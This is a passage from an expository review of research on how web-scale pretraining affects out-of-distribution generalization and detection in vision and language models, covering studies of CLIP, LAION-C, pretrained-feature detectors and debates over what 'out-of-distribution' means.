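Duplicates of 3.1% of the test pictures can account directly for at most 3.1 points of accuracy. Similar images could account for more, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed those too. They started from LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch, so that the large collection was no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was. They then retrained CLIP from scratch. The table shows accuracy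 in percent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | none | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

An ordinary ImageNet model that scores 68.34% on the standard test would classify roughly 14% of the sketches correctly. The pruned CLIP classified 44.78% correctly, so removing the closest pictures reduced its advantage from about 36 points to about 31. This is strong evidence against the idea that CLIP succeeds by recalling the test pictures or very similar ones.

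The pruning result does not show that CLIP can handle an unfamiliar style. Pruning made the *nearest* training image equally distant in LAION and ImageNet, but it did not equalize how many images lay just beyond that distance. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images with more than 90% of the similarity needed for removal, while ImageNet had 131,000. Many sketches also remained because they did not resemble any test sketch closely enough to be removed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) considered removing every sketch but could not decide what would count as one, for example whether to include a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

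### Removing the whole domain

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same group, called the remaining problem domain contamination. This means that the training data contain other items of the same kind or style as the test set, even if they contain no copy of any test item. For example, if the test set consists of drawings, training data with millions of other drawings have a great deal of domain contamination but no sample contamination.

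They sorted images by texture. A picture counted as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs and high-quality computer renders do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Collages and other mixtures counted as ambiguous. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on 13,000 of them, and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted into each group belonged there. These strict thresholds yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M, and left most of the collection unassigned. The test sets also needed cleaning, because at least 5% of the pictures in several of them belonged to the wrong group.

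They then trained CLIP models of the same design on sets of 57 million images each. The table shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over five natural and seven rendition test sets, all cleaned.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
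| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained only on natural images scored 17.81% on renditions, compared with 39.58% for the random-sample model, a ratio of 45%. It scored 2.7 points higher than the random-sample model on natural images, so it was not a worse model in general. On the uncleaned tests the ratio was 54%, so stray photographs among the renditions had hidden part of the loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues obtained similar ratios with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and they expect the result to hold for larger ones.

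The middle row of the table shows that training on clear renditions was enough to restore performance on them. The model in that row was trained on a set with 13 million renditions and no ambiguous images, and it did slightly better on renditions than the random-sample model. The natural set also lacks ambiguous images, but a general lack of variety from leaving them out can't explain why the model trained on it did worse on drawings.

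The two studies removed different images, which explains why CLIP's accuracy survived in the first and fell by more than half in the second. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) applied their classifiers to the collection that the first study had pruned against six test sets, they found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, compared with 7.9% of LAION-200M before pruning. By these figures, about 12 million of nearly 16 million clear renditions remained. The first study's CLIP therefore kept its high accuracy without the images most similar to each test drawing, but it still had millions of other drawings to learn from, and the later experiment shows that it needed images of that kind.

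This undercuts the earlier study's suggestion that scale and diversity had taught CLIP more generalizable features, at least as an explanation of its success on sketches. It also makes CLIP's benchmark scores a less reliable guide to how it behaves on new domains. The styles in ImageNet-R are largely in-distribution for LAION, so a high score on it is weak evidence about inputs that LAION does not cover.

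Some generalization remained, since an accuracy of 17.81% is far better than guessing among hundreds of class names. That figure may slightly overstate what a model can learn from photographs alone, because a precision of 98% still lets about a million images that are not natural into a set of 57 million. But the mixing experiments also suggest some transfer, because training sets with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On the shifted sets of photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), models trained only on natural images had about as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION-200M, so drawings do not explain CLIP's advantage on those sets. Varied web photographs may cover the domains of those sets as web drawings cover that of ImageNet-R, but checking this would require a classifier for "photographs like those in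 ObjectNet", which nobody has.

### New combinations of object and style

Removing all drawings from the training data is a severe test. A developer may care more about a milder one that removes drawings of only some things, since the web has photographs of almost everything but lacks drawings of many rarer things. The 2023 pruning study had left open whether CLIP could recognize sketches of dogs after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

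*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with specially built training sets. These combine captioned ImageNet photographs with pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. The researchers set aside one group of classes, always tested on that group in a single style, and varied which styles and classes the model trained on. The table gives accuracy on sketches, in percent.

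| Added to photographs of all classes | Accuracy on sketches of the set-aside classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of the other classes | 19.2 |
| Other art styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other art styles and sketches of the other classes | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of the set-aside classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings and the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model had seen almost no sketches. This supports the idea that training on varied styles also helps with styles outside the training mixture. The model still scored 14.2 points lower than one trained on sketches of the tested classes.

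Training on sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other art styles in the training data, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. Seeing a style for only some classes can therefore make a model worse at recognizing other classes in that style.

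Models did not generalize to doodles even when the training set included all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to how few internal features the network shares between doodles and other pictures. They also trained supervised classifiers on the same mixtures. These became more robust with more styles too, but the CLIP models consistently did better. That result is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that language supervision adds nothing when the images are the same. Both groups agree that the variety of images matters, but it now seems less certain that captions are irrelevant.

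### Distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and create test images that it probably lacks. The older standard was ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. ImageNet's training photographs were largely free of such corruptions. But when Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web-scraped dataset LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms, they easily found similar images. ImageNet-C is therefore OOD relative to ImageNet but no longer clearly so relative to web collections. It has also become easy, since the models they tested have an average accuracy near or above 60% even at the higher strengths.

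Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short coloured line segments.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.
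- **Luminance Checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Li, Klein and colleagues took 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied every distortion at five strengths, producing about 131,000 test pictures. They tested 58 vision models, and ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the pictures. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person completed 600 trials (11,400 across all participants), and in each trial saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose its category.

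The next table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the five distortion strengths. The last column gives the accuracy of one large model, ViT-Huge, before and after Li, Klein and colleagues trained it on pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model | ViT-Huge, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 → 80.6 |
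| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 → 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 → 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 → 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 → 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 → 97.8 |

The best models beat the best person on four distortions, nearly tied on Glitched and lost on Mosaic. Across all six distortions, the leading model scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and GPT-4o 54.1%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. If these distortions are as rare on the web as they seem, the leading models did much more than recognize kinds of images they had seen in training.

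The comparison with people somewhat favors the models. Each person apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the best human score for each distortion comes from about six people, while the best model score comes from many more models. The people also had to answer quickly. Some of the models' success may come from the background. At the highest strength, the stickers hide more than 90% of the object, yet some models still classify some of these pictures correctly, which Li, Klein and colleagues attribute to cues around the object. A model that recognizes a boat by the water around it may do badly on a boat in a garage, even if it does well on this benchmark. The models' mistakes also agreed only weakly with people's mistakes.

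### Difficulty as evidence of being OOD

Good performance on LAION-C is evidence of generalization only if its pictures are OOD relative to LAION. Li, Klein and colleagues argue that the pictures are OOD, partly because they are hard for models. If models solve a test set almost perfectly, they reason, either the models generalize very well or the set is not strictly OOD. If the same models do much worse on another set, that set is probably more OOD.

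This argument is circular as they use it. They chose distortions that challenged current models and tuned the strengths until either people or a standard vision model did no better than chance at the highest level. Because they built the low accuracy into the benchmark, it isn't evidence of what LAION contains. Difficulty is also a poor sign of unfamiliarity in general. A photograph taken in total darkness is hard to classify no matter how many dark photographs a model has trained on, because the information is missing.

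The difficulty argument also weakens the study's main finding. The best model classified 98.6% of the Luminance Checkerboard pictures correctly. If difficulty is the measure of how OOD images are, this suggests the checkerboards are not very OOD, but Li, Klein and colleagues count such results as successful generalization. Accuracy alone cannot show which interpretation is right. They built LAION-C because CLIP's scores on sketches were ambiguous in the same way.

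The LAION-C paper offers two other arguments that do not depend on accuracy. First, a search of LAION found corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. But the search it describes did not look for mosaics or glitches, which also exist on the web as art. Second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the averages and spreads of their features, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, but a distance between whole collections cannot show whether LAION includes a few thousand mosaics.

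The training experiment in the last column of the table is better evidence than difficulty, though Li, Klein and colleagues ran it only to show that the pictures are solvable. Training on the distortions raised ViT-Huge's accuracy by 10 to 43 points and barely changed its accuracy on undistorted pictures. The distorted pictures therefore contained information that the model had not learned to use, as one would expect if its earlier training had covered these distortions poorly. The gain was smallest for Luminance Checkerboard, where the model had little left to learn, so the case for calling that distortion unfamiliar is the weakest.

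Comparing models trained on similar data helps separate generalization from coverage of the test domains. Li, Klein and colleagues list two CLIP models that were both pretrained on LAION and had similar further training. The smaller one, a ViT-Base, scored 85.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 36.4% on LAION-C, while ViT-Huge scored 88.6% and 57.3%. If LAION contains some mosaics and glitches, both models had access to them, so coverage alone cannot explain why the gap was 21 points on distorted pictures but only 3 on ordinary ones. The larger model seems to have learned more from similar data.

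That complicates the result on renditions, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only a small ViT-Base in their domain-removal experiments. They expect other architectures to behave similarly, citing Fang and colleagues' finding that robustness depends on the training data. But that finding came from weak models, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' training set of 57 million images is small compared with the billions used for later models. These studies did not test whether a much larger model could generalize from photographs to drawings without training on drawings.

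## Whether pretraining made detection easy

Even a model that recognized every sketch and mosaic would still have to reject pictures whose class is not on its list. Pretraining might make that easier too. If a pretrained network already separates listed from unlisted classes, a simple score can detect the unlisted ones. Systems would still need a detector, but building one would hardly be a research problem. Hendrycks and colleagues found some early evidence of this in 2020, when the same confidence score separated unrelated texts from film reviews much better with pretrained transformers than with older models. Stronger results on images followed a year later.

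### Pretrained transformers on small pictures

One standard near-OOD test uses CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 other classes of animals, plants, household objects and vehicles. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) raised the best published AUROC on this test from about 0.85 to 0.96. Fort and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k (the full labelled ImageNet), fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-100 and applied the Mahalanobis score. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard for people too. Fort and colleagues also sorted a sample by hand and got an AUROC of about 0.96, though they don't claim that nobody could do better.

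The Mahalanobis score was three years old by then, so the improvement came from the features. In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues applied the same score to a network trained on CIFAR-100 alone. Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.587 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.803 for the simple MSP baseline. On one of the pretrained transformers, Mahalanobis did better, with 0.955 compared with 0.919 for MSP.

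Fort and colleagues also gave the detector a few examples of what it should reject. They trained a simple classifier on the network's features, with one output for each of the *K* ID classes and each of the *O* OOD classes, and used the total probability of the ID classes as the score:

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x), \qquad \text{where } \sum_{k=1}^{K+O} p(k \mid x) = 1$$

One image per OOD class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. This is useful to a developer who can list the OOD classes likely to appear, but it doesn't test detection of anything unforeseen. OpenOOD excludes this kind of setup because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, training on the OOD test classes turns detection into ordinary supervised classification.

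Pretraining did not guarantee a high AUROC. A ResNet pretrained on the same ImageNet-21k images scored only 0.817, below the earlier record. A larger ResNet scored 0.901, even though it classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the transformer that scored 0.955. On a genomics benchmark, where the pretraining used no labels, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.77, but detection was still far from easy.

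The boldest claim was in the subtitle of *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023), which calls pretrained language models "near perfect" at out-of-domain detection. The paper measured distances directly in the features of models such as RoBERTa, without fine-tuning. But out-of-domain texts differ in kind from the ID texts, and detecting that sort of difference is the easy task with images too. Fort and colleagues got an AUROC of around 0.98 or higher when the OOD pictures were house numbers or textures.

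### Why richer features help

A classifier needs only the features that separate its classes. A network trained only to tell sunflowers from turtles could sort them by colour, and it would then give a yellow car features similar to a sunflower's. A pretrained network has also learned to represent wheels, because they helped with other pictures. No sunflower or turtle has wheels, so the wheel feature hardly varies across ID pictures. If it averages 0 on those pictures with a variance of 0.01, a car with a value of 1 adds 1²/0.01 = 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, whatever its colour.

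Fort and colleagues illustrate this with real features of sunflowers, turtles and automobiles. In a network trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlapped and the cars had small Mahalanobis distances. The pretrained transformer separated the groups even before fine-tuning, but the cars' distances stood out clearly only afterwards. They suggest that pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a superficial cue that happens to work on its training set.

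Richer features do not necessarily improve a score based on the classifier's confidence. If a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on top, that classifier gives weight to features that separate sunflowers from turtles. Wheel features don't help separate them, so their weights stay near zero. The yellow car's logits then depend mostly on its colour, and the classifier can classify it as a sunflower with high confidence even though the pretrained features represent its wheels.

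### OOD inputs that resemble the pretraining data

The pictures in CIFAR-10 are small and blurry, unlike most of the photographs used for pretraining. A web service is more likely to receive pictures like those its model was pretrained on. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They counted a picture as OOD if its class was not on the task's list, and they used OOD pictures that resembled the pretraining data in both style and subject.

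Miyai and colleagues used networks pretrained on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. One had learned from labels, and the others were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from the pictures alone. They left each network unchanged, trained a linear classifier on top to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used MSP as the score. Their main OOD set, ImageNet-30, consists of new photographs from up to 30 ImageNet classes, such as acorns, excluding classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. The iNaturalist and SUN sets contain photographs that look like ImageNet's but show plants, animals and scenes outside its 1,000 classes. The table gives the AUROC for the ResNet-50 networks.

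| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.7% | 0.958 | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.883 |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | 92.2% | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 91.9% | 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.887 | 0.850 |
| MoCo v2 (self-supervised) | 90.4% | 0.694 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.848 |

All four networks classified CIFAR-10 about equally well, but their detection performance on ImageNet-30 differed greatly. MoCo v2 did worst on the pictures most like its pretraining data. When CIFAR-100 was the ID set, its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was 0.492, no better than guessing. More elaborate scores did not reliably help. GradNorm, which is based on gradients, had an AUROC of 0.172, so it usually scored the ImageNet photographs as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 pictures.

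Miyai and colleagues explain the difference by linear separability, which means that a flat boundary in the feature space can separate one class from the rest. Supervised pretraining pushes all pictures of a class toward the same point, so acorns form a tight cluster that usually lies outside the regions the linear classifier assigns to its own classes. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't do this, so the acorns are scattered. Some fall well inside the region for, say, frogs, and the classifier confidently labels them as frogs.

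Miyai and colleagues illustrate this account with a drawing, and their evidence for it is indirect, but it fits two other results. CLIP learned from captions to represent many kinds of pictures, so its features should also scatter unlisted classes. With a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was only 0.611. Fine-tuning a whole network should erase much of what it had learned about acorns. When MoCo v2 was fine-tuned this way, its AUROC rose to 0.930, close to the supervised network's 0.971.

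The second result helps explain the high scores reported by Fort and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole networks. Developers of systems built on large pretrained models often avoid full fine-tuning because of the cost, and on ImageNet it also reduces CLIP's robustness to covariate shift. Cheaper adaptation keeps more of the pretrained knowledge but can make the classifier's confidence a much worse detector.

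### Distances in the pretrained features

Miyai and colleagues' remedy was to ignore the classifier and measure distances in the pretrained features. The nearest-neighbour score (kNN) scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance from the input's vector *z* to *z*ₖ, the *k*-th closest vector among the ID training pictures:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\,\lVert z - z_k \rVert_2$$

It does little harm here that the acorn images are scattered, because detection only requires each one to be far from the CIFAR-10 images. The next table compares the AUROC of three scores, again with CIFAR-10 as ID. ViM combines a measure of how unusual the features are with the classifier's logits. The last column averages the results for all four networks on both OOD sets.

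| Score | Supervised, ImageNet-30 | MoCo v2, ImageNet-30 | Supervised, CIFAR-100 | MoCo v2, CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.958 | 0.694 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| kNN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.770 | 0.903 |
| ViM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.951 |

The perfect scores on ImageNet-30 probably overstate how well the methods recognize new classes. Miyai and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR pictures from 32 to 224 pixels, which left them blurry, while the ImageNet photographs were sharp. A distance in feature space could separate the two sets by sharpness alone. In the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, where both sets were blurry, kNN did worse than plain MSP.

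A fairer comparison uses Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs of objects, as the ID data. In this test, kNN raised MoCo v2's AUROC on ImageNet pictures from 0.854 to 0.964, and CLIP's from 0.864 to 0.904. Pretrained features thus contain information about unlisted classes that the classifier's confidence does not reflect, but detection is still imperfect when kNN uses that information. kNN also requires storing features of the ID training pictures and searching them for every input.

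### Whether familiar classes test detection of the unknown

The OOD classes in Fort and colleagues' experiment were not new to their networks either. ImageNet has many pictures of cats, cars and ships. When Zhang and colleagues wanted OOD training pictures for the CIFAR benchmarks, they started with 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. Fort and colleagues' transformers had therefore probably learned to classify many of the objects they later had to flag as OOD.

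Labels in pretraining may have made detection easier. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.888. A version pretrained with labels reached 0.931, even though Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning early so that both models classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. One possible reason is that labels produce tidier features in general.

Miyai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their supervised network had an AUROC of 0.958 on ImageNet-30, whose classes it had learned to name, but 0.873 and 0.899 on similar photographs from iNaturalist and SUN. SwAV, which had never seen the labels, did worse on ImageNet-30 than on the other two, so ImageNet-30 is not simply an easier set. Learning a class's label makes the class easier to reject, but seeing its images without labels can make it harder.

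These tests are still realistic for many systems. A food classifier has to reject a selfie, for example, and its network has probably seen many faces in pretraining. But a high score on familiar classes is weak evidence that a detector will catch pictures unlike anything on the web, and if the network was pretrained with labels, the score probably overstates how well it will catch them. Unfamiliar test classes are also hard to find. SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet, takes its 980 classes from ImageNet-21k, so any model pretrained on that collection may have learned them as labeled classes.

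### Results with ImageNet's thousand classes

Having more ID classes makes detection harder because more inputs resemble at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested detection scores on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. The best score had an AUROC of 0.957 on far-OOD images but 0.782 on near-OOD images. Better training raised the near-OOD AUROC to 0.822, the highest for any method in the benchmark at the time.

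Zhang and colleagues then compared three classifiers of similar size: one trained on ImageNet alone, zero-shot CLIP, and the large self-supervised image model DINOv2 with a linear classifier on top. CLIP was much better than the ImageNet model on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD results were inconclusive. DINOv2 beat the ImageNet model in every comparison. The researchers warned against drawing firm conclusions about CLIP, because most scores do not work with zero-shot classification and they could test only two simple ones.

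DINOv2's success seems to contradict Miyai and colleagues, who found that self-supervised networks were worse detectors than supervised ones. However, their supervised network had trained on labels for the OOD classes in ImageNet-30, whereas Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet model had trained only on labels for its ID classes. DINOv2 had also trained on far more images than the self-supervised networks Miyai and colleagues tested.

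OpenOOD also has a stricter setting, full-spectrum detection, in which a detector must accept ID classes in unfamiliar styles, such as a painting of a dog, and still reject new classes. MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for the ResNet-50, and most methods lost more than 10 points. The detectors were often reacting to style. CLIP kept its advantage on far-OOD images in this setting.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether OOD detection is still a problem with such features. Their simplest detector used DINOv2 without fine-tuning and scored pictures by kNN, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID. The table gives FPR@95, the share of OOD pictures wrongly accepted. NegPrompt uses CLIP and learns descriptions of what ID pictures do not show. The last row is Zhao and colleagues' method,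 which divides the ID classes into groups and trains a separate copy of DINOv2's last block for each.

| Detector | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with MSP | 25.0% | 57.1% | 53.7% | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| DINOv2 with kNN | 5.7% | 43.3% | 36.4% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| CLIP with NegPrompt | 6.3% | 27.6% | 22.9% | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| DINOv2 with Zhao and colleagues' method | 2.7% | 24.3% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 17.0% |

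A detector that uses plain distance in DINOv2's features performs nearly as well as a specialized method, which supports the claim that detection depends mostly on good features. But it still accepts more than a quarter of the OOD pictures, and the best method in the table accepts about one in six. Some of the accepted pictures from Places and SUN may not be mistakes, since a picture of a street or a kitchen can show objects from ImageNet's classes. With only 100 ImageNet classes as ID, the plain DINOv2 detector accepted 13.4%, so part of the error comes from the number of classes.

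The plain DINOv2 detector accepted just 8.9% of the pictures in ImageNet-O and NINCO, two sets chosen to be difficult, while NegPrompt accepted almost 50 percentage points more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's training, which preserves fine visual detail that captions leave out. However, these sets were considered difficult because earlier detectors did poorly on them, and DINOv2 did better on them than on the sets considered standard. Good near-OOD results on NINCO therefore don't show how DINOv2 would do on SSB-hard, which is about eight times as large and is not one of their two difficult sets.

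Adapting the features to the task did not reliably help. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four standard sets, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to a loss of generality. But Miyai and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning improved detection for small networks on CIFAR images. A developer can't assume that fine-tuning will help or hurt without testing it on the task, which is difficult when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

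### Language models as detectors

Similar methods work with large language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to May 2025, summarizes a study of Meta's LLaMA models in several sizes. The models were effective detectors without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on ID text improved them further. A simple score based on the angle between a new text's feature vector and those of ID texts was highly effective. The study attributes this to the models' vectors being spread evenly in all directions. If all texts had vectors pointing nearly the same way, it would be hard to tell from the angles which texts were alike.

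Another method in the survey uses the breadth of pretraining more directly. It compares how probable a text is under a language model fine-tuned on ID text with how probable it was under the same model before fine-tuning:

$$s_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)$$

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on messages from its customers. The log-probability of a question about a mortgage rises from −60 to −40 after fine-tuning, so the question scores 20. The log-probability of a line from a famous song falls from −15 to −18, so the line scores −3. By the tuned model's probability alone, the song would look more familiar than the mortgage question, because it is short and common on the web. Subtracting the pretrained model's log-probability corrects for this because that model already gives the song a high probability, so familiarity with OOD text helps this method.

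The survey gives no error rates for these methods, so it can't show that detection in text has become trivial. The LLaMA models are also older than the language models of 2026, which may have better features. Yang, Han and colleagues maintain that OOD detection "remains crucial" for large models because rare cases, new domains and adversarial inputs can still lead to confident mistakes. This supports the need for detectors but doesn't show how well they work. For models that take both images and text, the survey cites CARES, a medical benchmark that tests whether a model notices when a medical image differs greatly from those it was trained on.

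## The argument that the term loses meaning at web scale

Every detector in these experiments compared inputs with a dataset that someone had chosen as the in-distribution reference, such as CIFAR-100 or a bank's messages. A general-purpose language model has no such dataset. People bring it recipes, contracts and computer code, and the only obvious reference is whatever its developer trained it on. Some people therefore doubt that "out-of-distribution" still means anything for such a model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

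1. Web-scale training data include examples from almost every domain that a person would recognize, so hardly any real input comes from outside them.
2. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most leading models, so they cannot check whether a given input is an exception.
3. Developers train these models in several stages on different data, so "the training distribution" does not pick out a single thing.
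4. The term is useful only if someone can say which inputs are OOD.
5. Therefore, no usable line separates inputs inside the training distribution from inputs outside it.

The claim that the term has lost its meaning, and is not just hard to apply, depends mostly on the premise about coverage, and on what it takes for training data to cover an input. Secrecy limits what outsiders know, but the developer can still search the data, and an input can be OOD even if nobody outside the company can prove it. Secrecy also weakens the claim about coverage, since people who cannot see the data cannot be sure that it includes nearly everything. Having several training stages mainly calls for more careful wording. A plain question followed by a polite answer may be uncommon in web text but standard in the examples that later teach a model to follow instructions, so speakers have to say which stage they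 mean.

### Inputs that are new but cause no trouble

A contributor to an online AI safety forum questioned what would count as OOD for a language model. A classifier of dog breeds cannot name a cat, and a model fitted to a function on positive numbers has no data on negative ones, but it is hard to find an equivalent for a language model. The contributor defined a "fnurzle" as an object that is pink, round, made of glass, noisy, 2.5 inches across, corrugated and sparkly, and asked a model what would happen if someone dropped one in a living room. The text was almost certainly new to the model, but it sensibly answered that the fnurzle would probably shatter. The contributor granted that some inputs do seem OOD, such as 1,700 repetitions of "transom" or the garbled strings attackers add to prompts, but wondered whether ordinary language ever is.

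A reply proposed that OOD inputs are unusual inputs whose differences from normal ones may go unnoticed until they lead to unreasonable answers. The example was a thought experiment in which the only way to defuse a nuclear bomb is to say a racial slur, and GPT-3.5's answer was to let the bomb go off. The reply classed this prompt as OOD because the model gives reasonable answers in most normal circumstances. This definition keeps the connection between unfamiliarity and error, but it partly relies on the bad answer to classify the input, much as LAION-C's designers treated low accuracy as a sign that their pictures were OOD. A detector has to judge the input before anyone knows whether the answer is bad. The reply also attributed the answer to later training with human feedback. If that is right, the rarity of such prompts on the web may have had little to do with it.

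The fnurzle example shows why literal novelty is no use as a criterion. Language models read text as tokens, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. The number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 10^{94}$$

A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ distinct 20-token sequences. Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ possible sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible sequences, and the training set could contain at most one in ten million of them. Real text repeats more than this calculation suggests, for example in quotations and standard legal clauses, but most inputs longer than a sentence or two are new, so a detector of unseen text would flag most of them, including routine emails.

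Geometry offers another criterion. Researchers often say that a model interpolates when an input falls among its training examples and extrapolates when it falls beyond them, and they expect extrapolation to go worse. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, examined the usual definition, which draws the boundary at the convex hull of the training data. On a flat sheet, the convex hull of a set of pins is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, they cite a theorem on how many training examples *N* it takes before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull:

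$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

The theorem describes the limit of very large *d*, so it is only a rough guide for any particular case. At 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion examples, and a standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 dimensions. A network's features have far fewer dimensions, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested them. They took subsets of the 512 features of a network pretrained on ImageNet and measured the share of ImageNet test pictures that fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

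These test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they are in-distribution, and networks classify most of them correctly. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that deployed models almost always extrapolate, and that extrapolation in this sense is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform. More data would do little to prevent extrapolation, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

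*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objected that images often lie on a manifold, a simpler shape with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this and showed that even data along a single curved line can require exponentially many examples before new points are likely to fall inside their convex hull. A circle shows how both sides can be right. Its points differ only in angle, but a new point always falls outside the polygon that joins the training points, even if it lies between two that are almost touching. A nearest-neighbour detector would classify that point as familiar, so the result counts against using the hull as a boundary but not against scores based on distance.

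Nearly every input counts as new under these criteria and as old under a list of broad domains (cooking, law, programming). Neither approach helps predict mistakes. This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between new and old inputs, but predicting mistakes may not require one.

### Rare instead of absent

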